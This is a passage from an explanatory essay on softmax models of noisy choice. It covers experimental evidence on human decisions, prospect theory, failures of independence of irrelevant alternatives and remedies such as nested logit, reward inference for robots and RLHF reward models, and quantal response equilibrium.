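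People who give feedback in RLHF typically compare two answers at a time, and Pitis notes that IIA does not force the exponential form when there are only two options. Thurstone's normal noise would also satisfy IIA on any single pair and, as the earlier example showed, give almost the same predictions.

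## How closely do people's choices follow the softmax rule?

The softmax rule correctly predicts that people make fewer mistakes as the gap in utility between options grows, as Mosteller and Nogee and later Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found. But their results fit probit equally well, along with almost any other rule that makes this prediction. A more demanding test is to change how much thinking people can do and see whether β changes while the utilities stay the same.

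### Choosing in a hurry

Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, gave 30 people timed puzzles. Each puzzle showed six patches of black and white circles arranged around a centre. The participant had to colour three central circles black or white so that every patch matched the centre in at least one position, and only one of the eight possible colourings worked. After 90 practice puzzles of ten seconds each, participants attempted 285 more, each lasting 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds. They did not know the time limit in advance. Some solutions came up more often than others, so people could form habits.

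Ortega and Stocker fitted the version of softmax that includes a prior for habit. For each participant, they kept the utilities the same across all three time limits and let only β vary. The fitted β rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the time available. With less time, people's answers moved towards their habitual ones, which included the most common solution and the all-black and all-white colourings.

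Plain softmax fitted less well than the version with a prior, with an average error of 0.050 bits compared with 0.035. Part of that improvement is automatic, because the prior adds seven numbers per person, which Ortega and Stocker calculated from the same choices. Still, the drift towards habit is visible in the choice frequencies themselves.

Utilities fitted to people's choices can misrepresent their goals. The test included a puzzle that nobody had practised, which was the most common puzzle with its colours swapped. Participants had as much reason to solve it as any other, but the utilities that best fitted their answers were almost the same for every possible answer. These utilities reflected what people had learned to do, so an observer who used them to infer what people wanted would wrongly conclude that they hardly cared about that puzzle.

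### What noise cannot explain

When there are two options and β is above zero, softmax always gives the better one more than a 50% chance. So if a person steadily chooses the option with the lower utility, no value of β will fit, and the utilities must be wrong. The best-known correction is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. It replaces each amount of money x with a subjective value v(x), and each probability p with a decision weight w(p):

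v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If α is below 1, each extra euro counts for less than the one before. A λ above 1 produces loss aversion, and a γ below 1 gives too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. The value V of a gamble with one gain and one loss is the sum of each outcome's value times its weight. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated that α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

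Take the gamble with even chances of winning €20 and losing €10, which has an expected value of €5. On those estimates the gain has a value of 20^0.88 = 13.96, and the loss has a value of −2.25 × 10^0.88 = −17.07. The 50% chance gets a weight of 0.421 for the gain and 0.454 for the loss. So

V = 0.421 × 13.96 − 0.454 × 17.07 = −1.9

Refusing is worth zero, so this person should refuse. The weights can instead raise a gamble's value. A 5% chance of €100 also has an expected value of €5, but under prospect theory it is worth about as much as a sure €10.

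So far the theory has no randomness, so it predicts that the person will always refuse the first gamble. To allow for inconsistency, researchers apply the softmax rule with V in place of utility. With β = 1, the person then accepts the gamble 13% of the time. If utility were equal to money, softmax would predict acceptance 99% of the time at β = 1, and lowering β could only bring this down towards 50%.

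To fit the combined model, researchers find the values of α, λ, γ and β that together make the observed choices most probable. Someone who always refuses favourable bets with a possible loss raises the estimate of λ, and someone who gives different answers to the same question lowers the estimate of β. This only works if the gambles are varied enough. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, point out that λ and β cannot be separated when every outcome is a loss, because λ then multiplies every value and the choices depend only on the product βλ. Including gains as well avoids this problem, which is the same problem of scale that affects β in plain softmax.

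### Preferences that go in circles

Prospect theory still gives each gamble a value of its own, so a person who follows it cannot prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Softmax noise does not change this, because the odds of choosing A over C equal the odds of choosing A over B times the odds of choosing B over C. Someone who usually picks A over B and B over C must therefore pick A over C even more reliably.

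In 1969 Tversky looked for people who break this rule. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, with the prize falling by 25 cents and the chance of winning rising by 1/24 at each step. Participants saw the prizes as numbers but the chances as slices of a disc, which looked almost identical for neighbouring gambles. After a preliminary session, Tversky chose eight of 18 students and showed them each pair of gambles 20 times. Six tended to choose the larger prize when the gambles were neighbours and the better odds when they were far apart, so their preferences formed a cycle. Because Tversky selected his participants, the experiment is evidence that cycles happen, but not that they are common.

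A person's choice percentages can also form a cycle even if the person never held circular preferences. Suppose someone's ranking changes from day to day, and is equally often A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each ranking is consistent, yet the person picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober made this argument in 2011, and found that many supposed cases of intransitivity were compatible with changing but consistent rankings. Either way, softmax with one fixed set of utilities cannot produce such a cycle.

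Some economists explain cycles without any randomness. Suppose a knitter choosing a dress to make picks red over blue, blue over grey, and grey over red, and picks red when all three are available. In a shortlisting model, she rules out some options by one criterion, then chooses among the rest by another. Her choices fit this model if she drops grey whenever blue is available, and otherwise likes grey best, then red, then blue. In a limited-attention model, she has one stable ranking but doesn't notice every option. Her choices fit this model too if she likes red best, then blue, then grey, but overlooks red when the only other dress is grey. In a variant called overwhelming choice, large menus make people miss things they would notice in small ones. This variant can also explain her choices, with blue as her favourite.

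Akgün and Gerasimou's *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) tested these models on choices by members of a knitting website among four dresses (277 people, 11 menus) or five ponchos (336 people, 16 menus). A single ranking explained all the choices of 70% of the people in the dress experiment and 50% of those in the poncho experiment. For the remaining 82 people in the dress experiment and 167 in the poncho experiment, the table shows how many made choices that each model explained without error. It also shows this number for 10,000 simulated choosers who picked at random.

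| | Dresses: people | Dresses: random choosers | Ponchos: people | Ponchos: random choosers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting (strictest version) | 5% | 0.8% | 9% | 0.2% |
| Limited attention | 91% | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| Overwhelming choice | 62% | 35% | 62% | 21% |

The last column shows that limited attention could explain any set of choices in the poncho experiment, so its perfect score is not evidence for the model. Shortlisting explains few people's choices, but it also rarely explains random choices, so the fits it does achieve are stronger evidence.

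Akgün and Gerasimou then tested how well an ordinary preference ranking explains each person's choices if one or two of them count as mistakes. This usually left one possible ranking per person, and the average was 1.5. For 68% of the people in the dress data and 80% in the poncho data, the ranking fit more closely than it plausibly would if they had chosen at random. None of the fits from the limited-attention or overwhelming-choice models passed the same test. These results favour treating most of these people as slightly noisy maximisers. But each person saw each menu only once, so we can't tell from the data whether they would have repeated the "mistake".

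### Thousands of gambles

There is enough data on gambles to compare theories with a predictor that uses hardly any theory. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) describes choices13k, a dataset of 242,879 judgements on 13,006 pairs of gambles, with about 16 participants per pair. The largest earlier dataset had fewer than 300 pairs. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) analysed 9,831 of the choices13k pairs.

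Peterson and colleagues trained a neural network with a softmax layer at the end to learn the utility function that best predicted people's choices, rather than assuming a formula for it. They did the same for prospect theory, where the network also learned how to weight probabilities. They also trained a network with no constraints, which received all the information about both gambles and output a choice probability. They trained each model on about 9,000 pairs of gambles and tested it on about 1,000 others. The scores below are the percentages of pairs for which a model correctly predicted which gamble most people preferred.

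| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Softmax over expected utility, learned | 81.4% |
| Softmax over prospect theory, learned | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.8% |

Softmax over expected utility does well, and prospect theory adds less than one percentage point. The learned weighting curve exaggerated small and medium probabilities, but much less than in most earlier studies. Peterson and colleagues attribute this partly to their wider range of gambles, since the classic experiments used a few dozen problems. The payment scheme may also have reduced the effect of losses. In the wording that *SimBench* (2025) gives for these problems, participants received 10% of their winnings as a bonus and no bonus if their result was negative, so they could not lose their own money.

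The unconstrained network beats prospect theory by 2.5 points. Peterson and colleagues tested intermediate models and found that most of this advantage comes from letting a gamble's value depend on the other gamble. Softmax models normally assign each option a utility and then compare the utilities, but in these data the comparison seems to change the utilities. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) reached a similar result with a program that searched for short formulas to fit choices13k. The program rediscovered both expected utility and prospect theory, but its best formula used prospect-theory values and then counted only the respects in which each gamble was better than the other.

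Peterson and colleagues propose a mixture of theories, which closes most of the gap while remaining readable. It switches between two utility functions, one with loss aversion and one without, and between two weighting curves, one of which is a straight line. Which ones it uses depends on features of both gambles, such as the largest and smallest possible outcomes. When every outcome of one gamble beats every outcome of the other, a special rule predicts that a fixed proportion of people will choose the worse gamble, however much worse it is. Softmax is supposed to improve on this kind of fixed error rate, but a fixed rate makes sense if these errors come from haste or misreading rather than difficulty in weighing the options.

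Some of the 15% of pairs that even the network gets wrong reflect sampling chance rather than undiscovered psychology. If 55% of all people would prefer gamble A, a group of sixteen who each answered once would show a majority for B about a quarter of the time, which no model could predict. The network's score is therefore a lower bound on how predictable people are, and the gap between a theory and the network is a lower bound on how much the theory is missing.

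### Centaur

Gambles are only a small part of human behaviour. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to build one predictor for many kinds of experiment. They wrote out 160 psychological experiments as text, covering 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on the data from 90% of the participants and tested the resulting model, Centaur, on the other 10%.

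The measure was negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what the person actually did. Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama before fine-tuning and 0.56 for a set of 14 specialised models, including prospect theory. This means Centaur typically gave a person's actual response a probability of about 64%, compared with about 57% for the specialised models. Centaur predicted responses better in all but one experiment.

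The comparison was somewhat unequal because Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters for everybody in each specialised model, whereas Centaur's input included each participant's earlier choices. Some of Centaur's lead may come from adjusting to how cautious or careless each participant is, which a prospect theory model could also do if λ and β were fitted to each participant.

Xie and Zhu, and separately Liu and Ding, reported in 2025 that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when they removed the task instructions or left only the record of past choices. This suggested that it was exploiting patterns such as people's tendency to repeat themselves. But each pair examined only four experiments. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) examined 27, using eight smaller models they had trained on Centaur's data. They measured how much of a model's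 advantage over guessing remained as they removed parts of the text.

| What the model could read | Advantage over guessing that remained |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Past choices, with placeholders for what the person saw and the results | −12% |
| Past choices only | −26% |

Models of this kind therefore depend on what the participant saw, at least on average. Oh and Gobet also found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments, which is evidence against the idea that Centaur's size was important. In unfamiliar experiments, however, the larger models were clearly better, and only three of the 14 models Oh and Gobet trained beat the best language model without such training.

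Another objection is that a model can predict behaviour without explaining it. Pirolli (2025) argues in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of cognition and towards a model of behaviour that leaves cognition out. Oh and Gobet largely agree, and suggest using such models to estimate a noise ceiling, the best possible prediction given that people are partly random. Models of very different sizes all reached nearly the same score on familiar experiments, so they may be close to that ceiling. If so, the gap between 0.56 and 0.44 is mostly regular behaviour that the specialised theories have missed, and much of what remains is noise.

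Binz and colleagues used the gap between a simple rule's fit and Centaur's to improve the rule. In the experiment they examined, people chose between two products using good or bad ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The first rule they tried, suggested by a language model other than Centaur, counts good ratings and consults the most reliable expert only to break ties. It scored 181.7 on a measure of misfit, against 72.5 for Centaur. In the responses that Centaur predicted and the rule did not, they saw people siding with a reliable expert against the majority. They therefore replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two considerations, and the misfit fell to 71.7.

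The final model is softmax with a single β and a better utility function. The researchers designed it after looking at the same responses, so it matches them closely partly because it was built to. Still, what looked like noise under the old utility function turned out to be regular, and the softmax layer needed no change.

### Do language models expect people to be too rational?

Centaur learned from records of human choices. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about people, can already predict how people choose. They asked models from 2024 which gamble a person would pick in each of the 9,831 pairs from choices13k. The table gives correlations for models that reasoned step by step before answering.

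| | With people's actual choices | With choosing the higher expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People | | 0.48 |

GPT-4o predicted that people would take the gamble with the higher expected value in about 97% of pairs. Asking for the percentage of people who would choose each gamble gave similar results, so the yes-or-no format was not the main cause. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to humans' actual choices. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions followed expected value less closely but were no more accurate about people. GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities.

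People also assume that others are more rational than they really are. In a second task, Liu and colleagues had the models infer what somebody liked from that person's choices, and compared the answers with those of human observers. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with the human ones, and both were close to what one would infer by assuming a rational chooser. People can therefore think a model understands others well even when it predicts their behaviour badly.

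The evidence for newer models is less direct. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models predict individual responses in a larger collection of experiments, with 208,021 participants. They compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions or to reason. The further training made predictions worse in almost every comparison. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the drop in accuracy grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved. These effects are small and measure overall accuracy, so they do not establish that newer models expect people to be more rational than they are. Overconfidence alone does not explain the worse predictions, because it would not change how often a model's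 most likely answer matched the person's response, and those matches became less frequent after the further training.

Most other recent tests have models make their own choices rather than predict people's. Ge and colleagues gave three pairs of gambles, in many versions, to 20 models and 360 people. The choices of leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, had correlations of 0.86 or more with those of a perfect maximiser of expected value, compared with 0.14 for people. The human figure is low partly because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took a gamble 99% of the time when its expected value was higher than that of the sure alternative, and 3% when it was lower. The much weaker GPT-4o-mini took the gamble 83% and 54% of the time in the same two cases.

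The trend depends on the kind of task. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran a wide set of behavioural economics experiments on several families of models, and found that larger and more advanced models became more rational in tasks about beliefs but more human-like in tasks about preferences. A model's own choices also may not show how it predicts people will choose, although the 2024 models gave similar answers whether Liu and colleagues asked them to predict a person's choices or to act as a person.

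Training on human data can correct at least part of the problem. In the 2026 study, Centaur predicted people's behavior better than the model it was built from, by 0.28 standard deviations on average, in experiments that were not in its training data. A designer who needs a model of human choice therefore has reason to train or test it on what people do, because a language model's general knowledge of people or reasoning ability does not guarantee that it will predict their mistakes.

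## What goes wrong when options are alike or the choice set is misjudged?

Most of the evidence so far comes from choices between two options. For larger menus, IIA implies that adding an option reduces the probability of every existing option by the same fraction. This fails when the new option closely resembles an existing one. The softmax denominator also sums over all the available options, so a learner with the wrong list of options will misinterpret the choice.

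### Red buses and blue buses

In 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu reviewed Luce's book and objected to the axiom with an example about records. A listener picks a Debussy quartet over a Beethoven symphony 60% of the time. The shop then adds a second recording of the same symphony, under another conductor, which the listener likes exactly as much as the first. By Luce's axiom, the odds of Debussy against each Beethoven record stay at 3 to 2, so the listener would pick Debussy three times in seven, or 43%. Adding the second recording would therefore be enough to make the listener choose Beethoven more often than Debussy.

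Transport researchers illustrate the same problem with buses. In Bierlaire's version, in *Nested logit models*, a car and a bus take equally long, so softmax gives each a 50% chance. If some buses are red and others blue, and the model counts them as separate options, the car's share drops to a third. But the colour of a bus shouldn't affect whether people drive, so the car should keep about 50% and each colour of bus should get about 25%. This changes the odds of choosing the car over a red bus from 1:1 to 2:1.

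The random utility derivation of softmax wrongly gives every option its own independent noise. A traveller with a heavy suitcase has a reason to avoid both buses, but softmax gives the blue bus a separate noise draw and therefore an extra chance to beat the car. Yellott's tray of drinks avoided this problem only because it held ten servings of each drink. With ten cups of coffee, one cup of tea and one glass of milk, all equally good, softmax would raise coffee's share from 33% to 83%.

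Pitis applies the objection to a language model choosing among eleven answers of equal value, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. Softmax gives the ten paraphrases together about 91% of the probability and the other answer about 9%.

### The attraction effect

Adding an option can also increase the share of people who choose a similar one. In 1982 the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that this happened when the added option was clearly worse than the similar one but not worse than the other existing option. Psychologists call this the attraction effect.

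Dan Ariely asked 100 MIT students to choose among subscriptions to *The Economist*. Sixteen chose web access for $59, 84 chose print and web for $125, and nobody chose print alone, which also cost $125. When Ariely left out the print-only offer, 68 chose web access and 32 chose print and web. Including the print-only offer changed the odds from about 2 to 1 in favour of web access to about 5 to 1 against it. A softmax learner with β = 1 would estimate the utility of print and web as 1.66 units above that of web access from choices on the longer menu, but 0.75 units below it from choices on the shorter one.

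Adding an inferior option can make people more likely to choose a similar but better one. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) rules out this attraction effect. So does every random utility model, even one with correlated noise, because adding an option can never increase the chance that an existing option has the highest utility draw. To explain the effect, a model must let the menu change what people notice or how they value things, as in rational inattention or the context-dependent networks that Peterson and colleagues trained on gambles. How much a designer should worry about the effect depends on the setting. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found in 2014 that it appeared when people compared numbers, such as prices and quality ratings, but seldom when they saw pictures or tried the products themselves.

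### Nested logit

The standard repair for the bus problem is nested logit, which McFadden developed in the 1970s. The modeller sorts the options into groups, or nests, and splits the choice into two stages. Each nest k gets a value that combines the utilities of the options inside it:

W(k) = (1/βₖ) log Σ exp(βₖu(a))

The person chooses a nest by the softmax rule, with a parameter μ, and then an option within it, with the nest's own parameter βₖ:

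P(k) = exp(μW(k)) / Σ exp(μW(j))

P(a | k) = exp(βₖu(a)) / Σ exp(βₖu(b))

The probability of an option is the probability of its nest times the probability of choosing the option within that nest. In the bus example, if the car has its own nest, both buses share another, and every utility is zero, then the car's nest is worth 0 and the bus nest is worth (log 2)/βₖ. The car's probability is therefore 1/(1 + 2^(μ/βₖ)), which depends only on the ratio of μ to βₖ.

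| μ/βₖ | Car | Each bus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 29.3% |
| 0.1 | 48.3% | 25.9% |
| Approaching 0 | 50% | 25% |

At a ratio of 1, the formula reduces to plain softmax. As the ratio falls, the second bus takes more of its riders from the first bus and fewer from the car. The same formula gives Pitis's distinct answer 24% at a ratio of 0.5 and 44% at 0.1.

TFResource's *Chapter 8 Nested Logit Model* derives the rule by splitting each option's random term into an independent part and a part shared with the rest of its nest. The suitcase belongs in the shared part. The correlation between the random terms of two options in a nest is 1 − (μ/βₖ)², so a ratio μ/βₖ of 0.5 gives a correlation of 0.75. IIA still holds within a nest because the random terms there differ only in their independent parts.

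The modeler has to choose the nests before fitting the model, and many options fit in more than one. For example, a shared taxi is like a car in comfort but like a bus in carrying strangers. Cross-nested versions let an option belong partly to several nests, but they need more parameters. When μ is no larger than βₖ, nested logit is still a random utility model, so it cannot produce the attraction effect.

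### Similar paths for a robot

Nests suit options that fall into natural groups. A robot arm can move a cup across a table along infinitely many paths, each shading into the next, so there is no obvious place to draw the lines. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, replaced the groups with a measure of similarity. Their model, LESS (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections), divides each path's softmax weight by the amount of similar company it has:

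P(x) ∝ exp(R(x)) / Σ s(x, y)

Here R(x) is the total reward of path x, and s(x, y) measures how similar paths x and y are in the features the robot tracks, such as distance from a laptop. Similarity is highest for identical paths and falls along a bell curve as their features differ more. The curve's width sets how close two paths must be to count as similar. Suppose there are four equally good paths around an obstacle, three close together on the right and one on the left. Each right-hand path has a density of about three, so LESS gives the left path 50%, while softmax gives it 25%.

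Bobu and colleagues tested this case on 77 people recruited online, after excluding three who failed an attention check. One group chose between a left path and a right path around an obstacle, and 47.5% went left. The other group saw two extra paths on the right. Softmax predicted from the first group's choices that 23% of the second group would go left, while LESS predicted 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%, a statistically significant difference from the softmax prediction but not from the LESS prediction.

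The second group had only 37 people, so the result is compatible with a true share from about 26% to 56%. Nested logit can match the observed 41% exactly, but only because its ratio can be adjusted, in this case to about a quarter. The experiment is good evidence against counting the three right-hand paths as unrelated, but it only weakly constrains how far people merge them.

Crowding also affects what a learner concludes. Suppose a robot compares the hypothesis that a person is indifferent between the sides with the hypothesis that they value the side they took by two extra units. With β = 1, a softmax learner that sees the person go left favours a preference for the left by 2.8 to 1. If the person takes one of the three right-hand paths, the learner favours a preference for the right by only 1.3 to 1, because the neighbouring paths would have been just as good. A LESS learner favours a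 preference for the chosen side by 1.8 to 1 in both cases. If people do treat similar paths as one option, softmax learns too little from choices in crowded regions and too much from choices in sparse ones. In Bobu and colleagues' simulations, each model inferred rewards better than the other when the simulated people chose according to that model.

In a test on a real robot, 12 people guided a seven-jointed arm as it carried a coffee mug. Their three tasks were to keep the mug close to the table, away from a laptop, and away from their own bodies. Summing over every possible path is impossible, so programs approximate the denominator with a random sample. Bobu and colleagues drew ten samples of each size, from 10 to 1,000 paths, and measured how much the inferred preferences varied between samples. On the laptop task, LESS was more consistent with up to 100 paths, and the two models were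 equally consistent with 300 or more. LESS had a similar advantage on the table task, but the body task did not follow this pattern.

When the robot pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, softmax was the more consistent of the two models. Bobu and colleagues suggest that this was because a few demonstrations in sparse regions dominated softmax's conclusions every time. But no one knew the participants' true rewards, so the arm experiment cannot show which model inferred them more accurately.

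### Options the person never considered

So far the learner has known which options were available. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) examined what happens when the learner is wrong about them. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, and a shopper buys the expensive one in flashy packaging because it is the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

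Suppose the robot thinks she prefers either the flashy pack or the cheap one by one unit. With β = 1, buying the flashy pack once favours the first hypothesis by 2.7 to 1. If she buys it on five trips in a row because she overlooks the cheap pack, the odds reach 148 to 1. If the robot knew that she had only one pack in view each time, it would learn nothing about her preference from the five purchases. Simon's distinction between the options available and the options considered therefore matters a great deal to a learner. Treating her as noisier, with a lower β, would only make the robot's unwarranted confidence grow more slowly.

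Freedman and colleagues compared different mismatches by simulating a person demonstrating routes across four grids containing lava and a goal worth 2 points. The person picked the best route from one set, while the robot assumed the person was choosing from a different set. Regret is how much less reward the robot earned than it would have if it had known the person's true options, so a negative number means that the mistake helped. The middle column refers to the best route in either set.

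| Options the robot assumed | Did the person have the best route? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's and more | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's and some others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the person's and more | No | 0.23 |
| Some of the person's and some others | No | 2.06 |

When the person had the best route, mistakes did almost no harm on average. There is a proof for the top two rows. If the person would make the same choice from either set, swapping the robot's set with the person's reverses the sign of the regret. The regrets therefore cancel on average if both arrangements are equally likely, though individual cases can still go badly.

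The bottom row is much worse because the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set. In one simulation, the person had only two poor routes and took the one that crossed slightly less lava. Every other route in the robot's set was shorter and crossed even less lava. The robot inferred that the person preferred long routes through lava, the opposite of the truth. Such failures were rare, since the median regret was zero in every row, but the largest single loss in the bottom row was almost 25.

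A realistic habit can cause a similar problem. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as someone might on hearing the word "goal". The best route avoided the lava but never reached the goal, so the person didn't consider it. The robot assumed the person had rejected it, which led to a regret of 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming too many options, because this makes the disastrous kind of mismatch less likely. This would not help with the peanuts, where the robot's mistake is to include a pack the shopper never noticed. A robot can also detect some mistakes. If a person chooses something outside the assumed set, the set must be wrong, and the robot can then fall back on a safe policy or ask. It cannot in general work out from choices alone what a person noticed, since limited attention can explain almost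 any pattern of choices, as it did with the ponchos.

### Near-duplicate answers in language-model training

In RLHF, developers usually fit a reward model, which scores each answer, by assuming that annotators choose among answers by the softmax rule. Near-duplicates are common because the language models that write the answers often produce the same content in different words. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) showed in *RLHF and IIA* that, under the softmax assumption, near-duplicates can make training reward the less popular kind of answer.

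Suppose 60% of people want one kind of answer and 40% want another, and each menu has two answers of the popular kind and one of the other. People who want the popular kind don't care which of the two they get, so each of those two answers receives 30% of the choices, while the less popular kind's only answer receives 40%. Softmax can match these figures only by giving that answer the highest score. With one answer of each kind, the split would be 60 to 40, and the popular answer would score higher.

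Xu and colleagues produced this reversal with real language models. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. Annotators simulated with GPT-4 chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. When each menu had one answer from each model, the reward model trained on these choices almost always scored GPT-4's higher. When each menu had three answers from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5, it tended to score GPT-3.5's higher, because the 70% was split among three answers, giving each about 23%, while GPT-3.5's single answer got 30%.

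In this setting, the scores reverse if the popular kind makes up a larger share of the answers on mixed menus than of the annotators' choices. Here it made up 75% of the answers and 70% of the choices. A model that tends to give the answers people like is therefore more prone to this reversal.

Ordinary reward models fail this way only with menus of three or more answers, and most RLHF data consist of pairs. Xu and colleagues suggest converting choices from longer menus into pairs, but the method of conversion matters. If the chosen answer counts as beating each of the others, the short answer gets three wins 30% of the time, and the informative answers together get one win against it 70% of the time. The short answer still comes out ahead, by an average of 0.9 wins to 0.7 per menu. If annotators rank all four answers, the informative ones win by 2.1 to 0.9.

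Some training methods fail even when each choice is between only two answers. One is inclusive learning, which aims to make a model's answers reflect the spread of opinion. It scores each answer by the probability the model gives it. Suppose the 60% want an idea with 10 possible wordings and the 40% want one with 100. The method learns to make each wording of the popular idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other, so the popular idea appears only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers, because there are more ways to write a long answer than a short one.

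### Remedies since 2025

Near-duplicate answers can also distort an ordinary reward model trained on pairwise comparisons if annotators disagree. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) builds on the fact that, when every pair has equal data, such a model ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others. That average depends on which other answers are in the data.

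For example, annotators might compare descriptions of Paris that stress romance, art or food. Seventy per cent rank them romance, art, food, and the rest rank them art, food, romance. Romance beats each of the others 70% of the time. Art beats romance 30% of the time and food 100% of the time, an average of 65%, so romance gets the higher score. Adding a second, almost identical description of food raises art's average to 77%, and art overtakes romance although the annotators' preferences have not changed.

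Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that resemble others. They represent each answer as a point in space and weight it by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer. A near-duplicate then shares its neighbour's weight and leaves the other weights almost unchanged. If the two food descriptions share a single weight, romance again leads by 70% to 65%. They proved that adding a close enough duplicate barely changes the weighted scores. They also ran a simulation with descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini. Adding duplicates moved the top score from romance to art under the standard method but hardly affected the weighted method. Because the researchers chose the annotators' tastes and the duplicates, the simulation does not show how often this happens in real training data.

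The weights also depend on how one measures similarity. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the designer must now decide which answers count as close, instead of having to find duplicates. LESS and nested logit require the same decision. Pitis suggests grouping similar answers into nests for RLHF, and in 2026 still described this as an open direction.

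Another approach, the maximal lottery, uses no scores. It assigns each answer a probability of being given, chosen so that no other set of probabilities would win more than half of the comparisons against it. In the Paris example it always picks romance, which beats each rival by 70 to 30, however many food descriptions there are. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a simulation in which adding a third answer made standard RLHF switch from the majority's favourite to its rival, while the lottery method kept the favourite. The method makes the trained model's output more stable without assuming that any annotator's choices satisfy IIA. But Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee covers only exact duplicates, and that a near-duplicate can change the lottery however closely it matches the original.

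## What changes when people's choices depend on one another?

In every example so far, an option was worth the same whatever anyone else chose. But a driver at a junction can't tell whether pulling out is a good idea without predicting what the other driver will do, and the other driver has the same problem. If both make mistakes, each should also allow for the other's mistakes. A model of such choices therefore has to include what people expect of each other as well as the errors they make.

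Game theorists usually start from Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own behaviour. It doesn't allow for mistakes, and it often predicts people's behaviour badly.

### Quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, kept the idea of equilibrium but replaced perfect choice with noisy choice. In the usual version of quantal response equilibrium (QRE), each player follows the softmax rule and knows the probabilities with which the others choose. For two players,

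P₁(a) = exp(βU₁(a, P₂)) / Σ exp(βU₁(b, P₂))

P₂(a) = exp(βU₂(a, P₁)) / Σ exp(βU₂(b, P₁))

where U₁(a, P₂) is player 1's average payoff from action a when player 2 chooses with probabilities P₂. Each player's probabilities appear in the other's equation, so both equations must hold at once. A solution is a fixed point, which means that putting the probabilities into the right-hand sides gives the same probabilities back. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that a solution always exists, and that solutions approach Nash equilibria as β grows.

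One of the experiments they analysed was a lopsided game of matching pennies by the economist Jack Ochs. Row and Column each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. Row wins about 1.11 cents if both choose heads and 0.28 cents if both choose tails. Column wins 1.11 cents if the choices differ. All amounts are in 1982 US cents.

In the Nash equilibrium, each player must make heads and tails equally good for the other, since a player who preferred one would always choose it. Column therefore plays heads 20% of the time, and Row plays heads half the time. Oddly, Row's larger prize for heads affects only Column's behaviour.

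To find the QRE, write q for Row's probability of heads and p for Column's. Then

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(1.39p − 0.28)))

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(1.11 − 2.23q)))

Row plays heads more often when Column does, and Column plays heads less often when Row does, so only one pair of probabilities satisfies both equations. At β = 1.5, Row plays heads with probability q = 60.8% and Column with probability p = 41.1%. When Column plays this way, heads is worth an average of 0.46 cents to Row and tails 0.16 cents. Multiplying the difference by 1.5 and applying the softmax rule gives Row's 60.8%.

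| | Row plays heads | Column plays heads |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 50% | 50% |
| β = 1.5 | 60.8% | 41.1% |
| β = 10 | 55.8% | 21.7% |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 20% |

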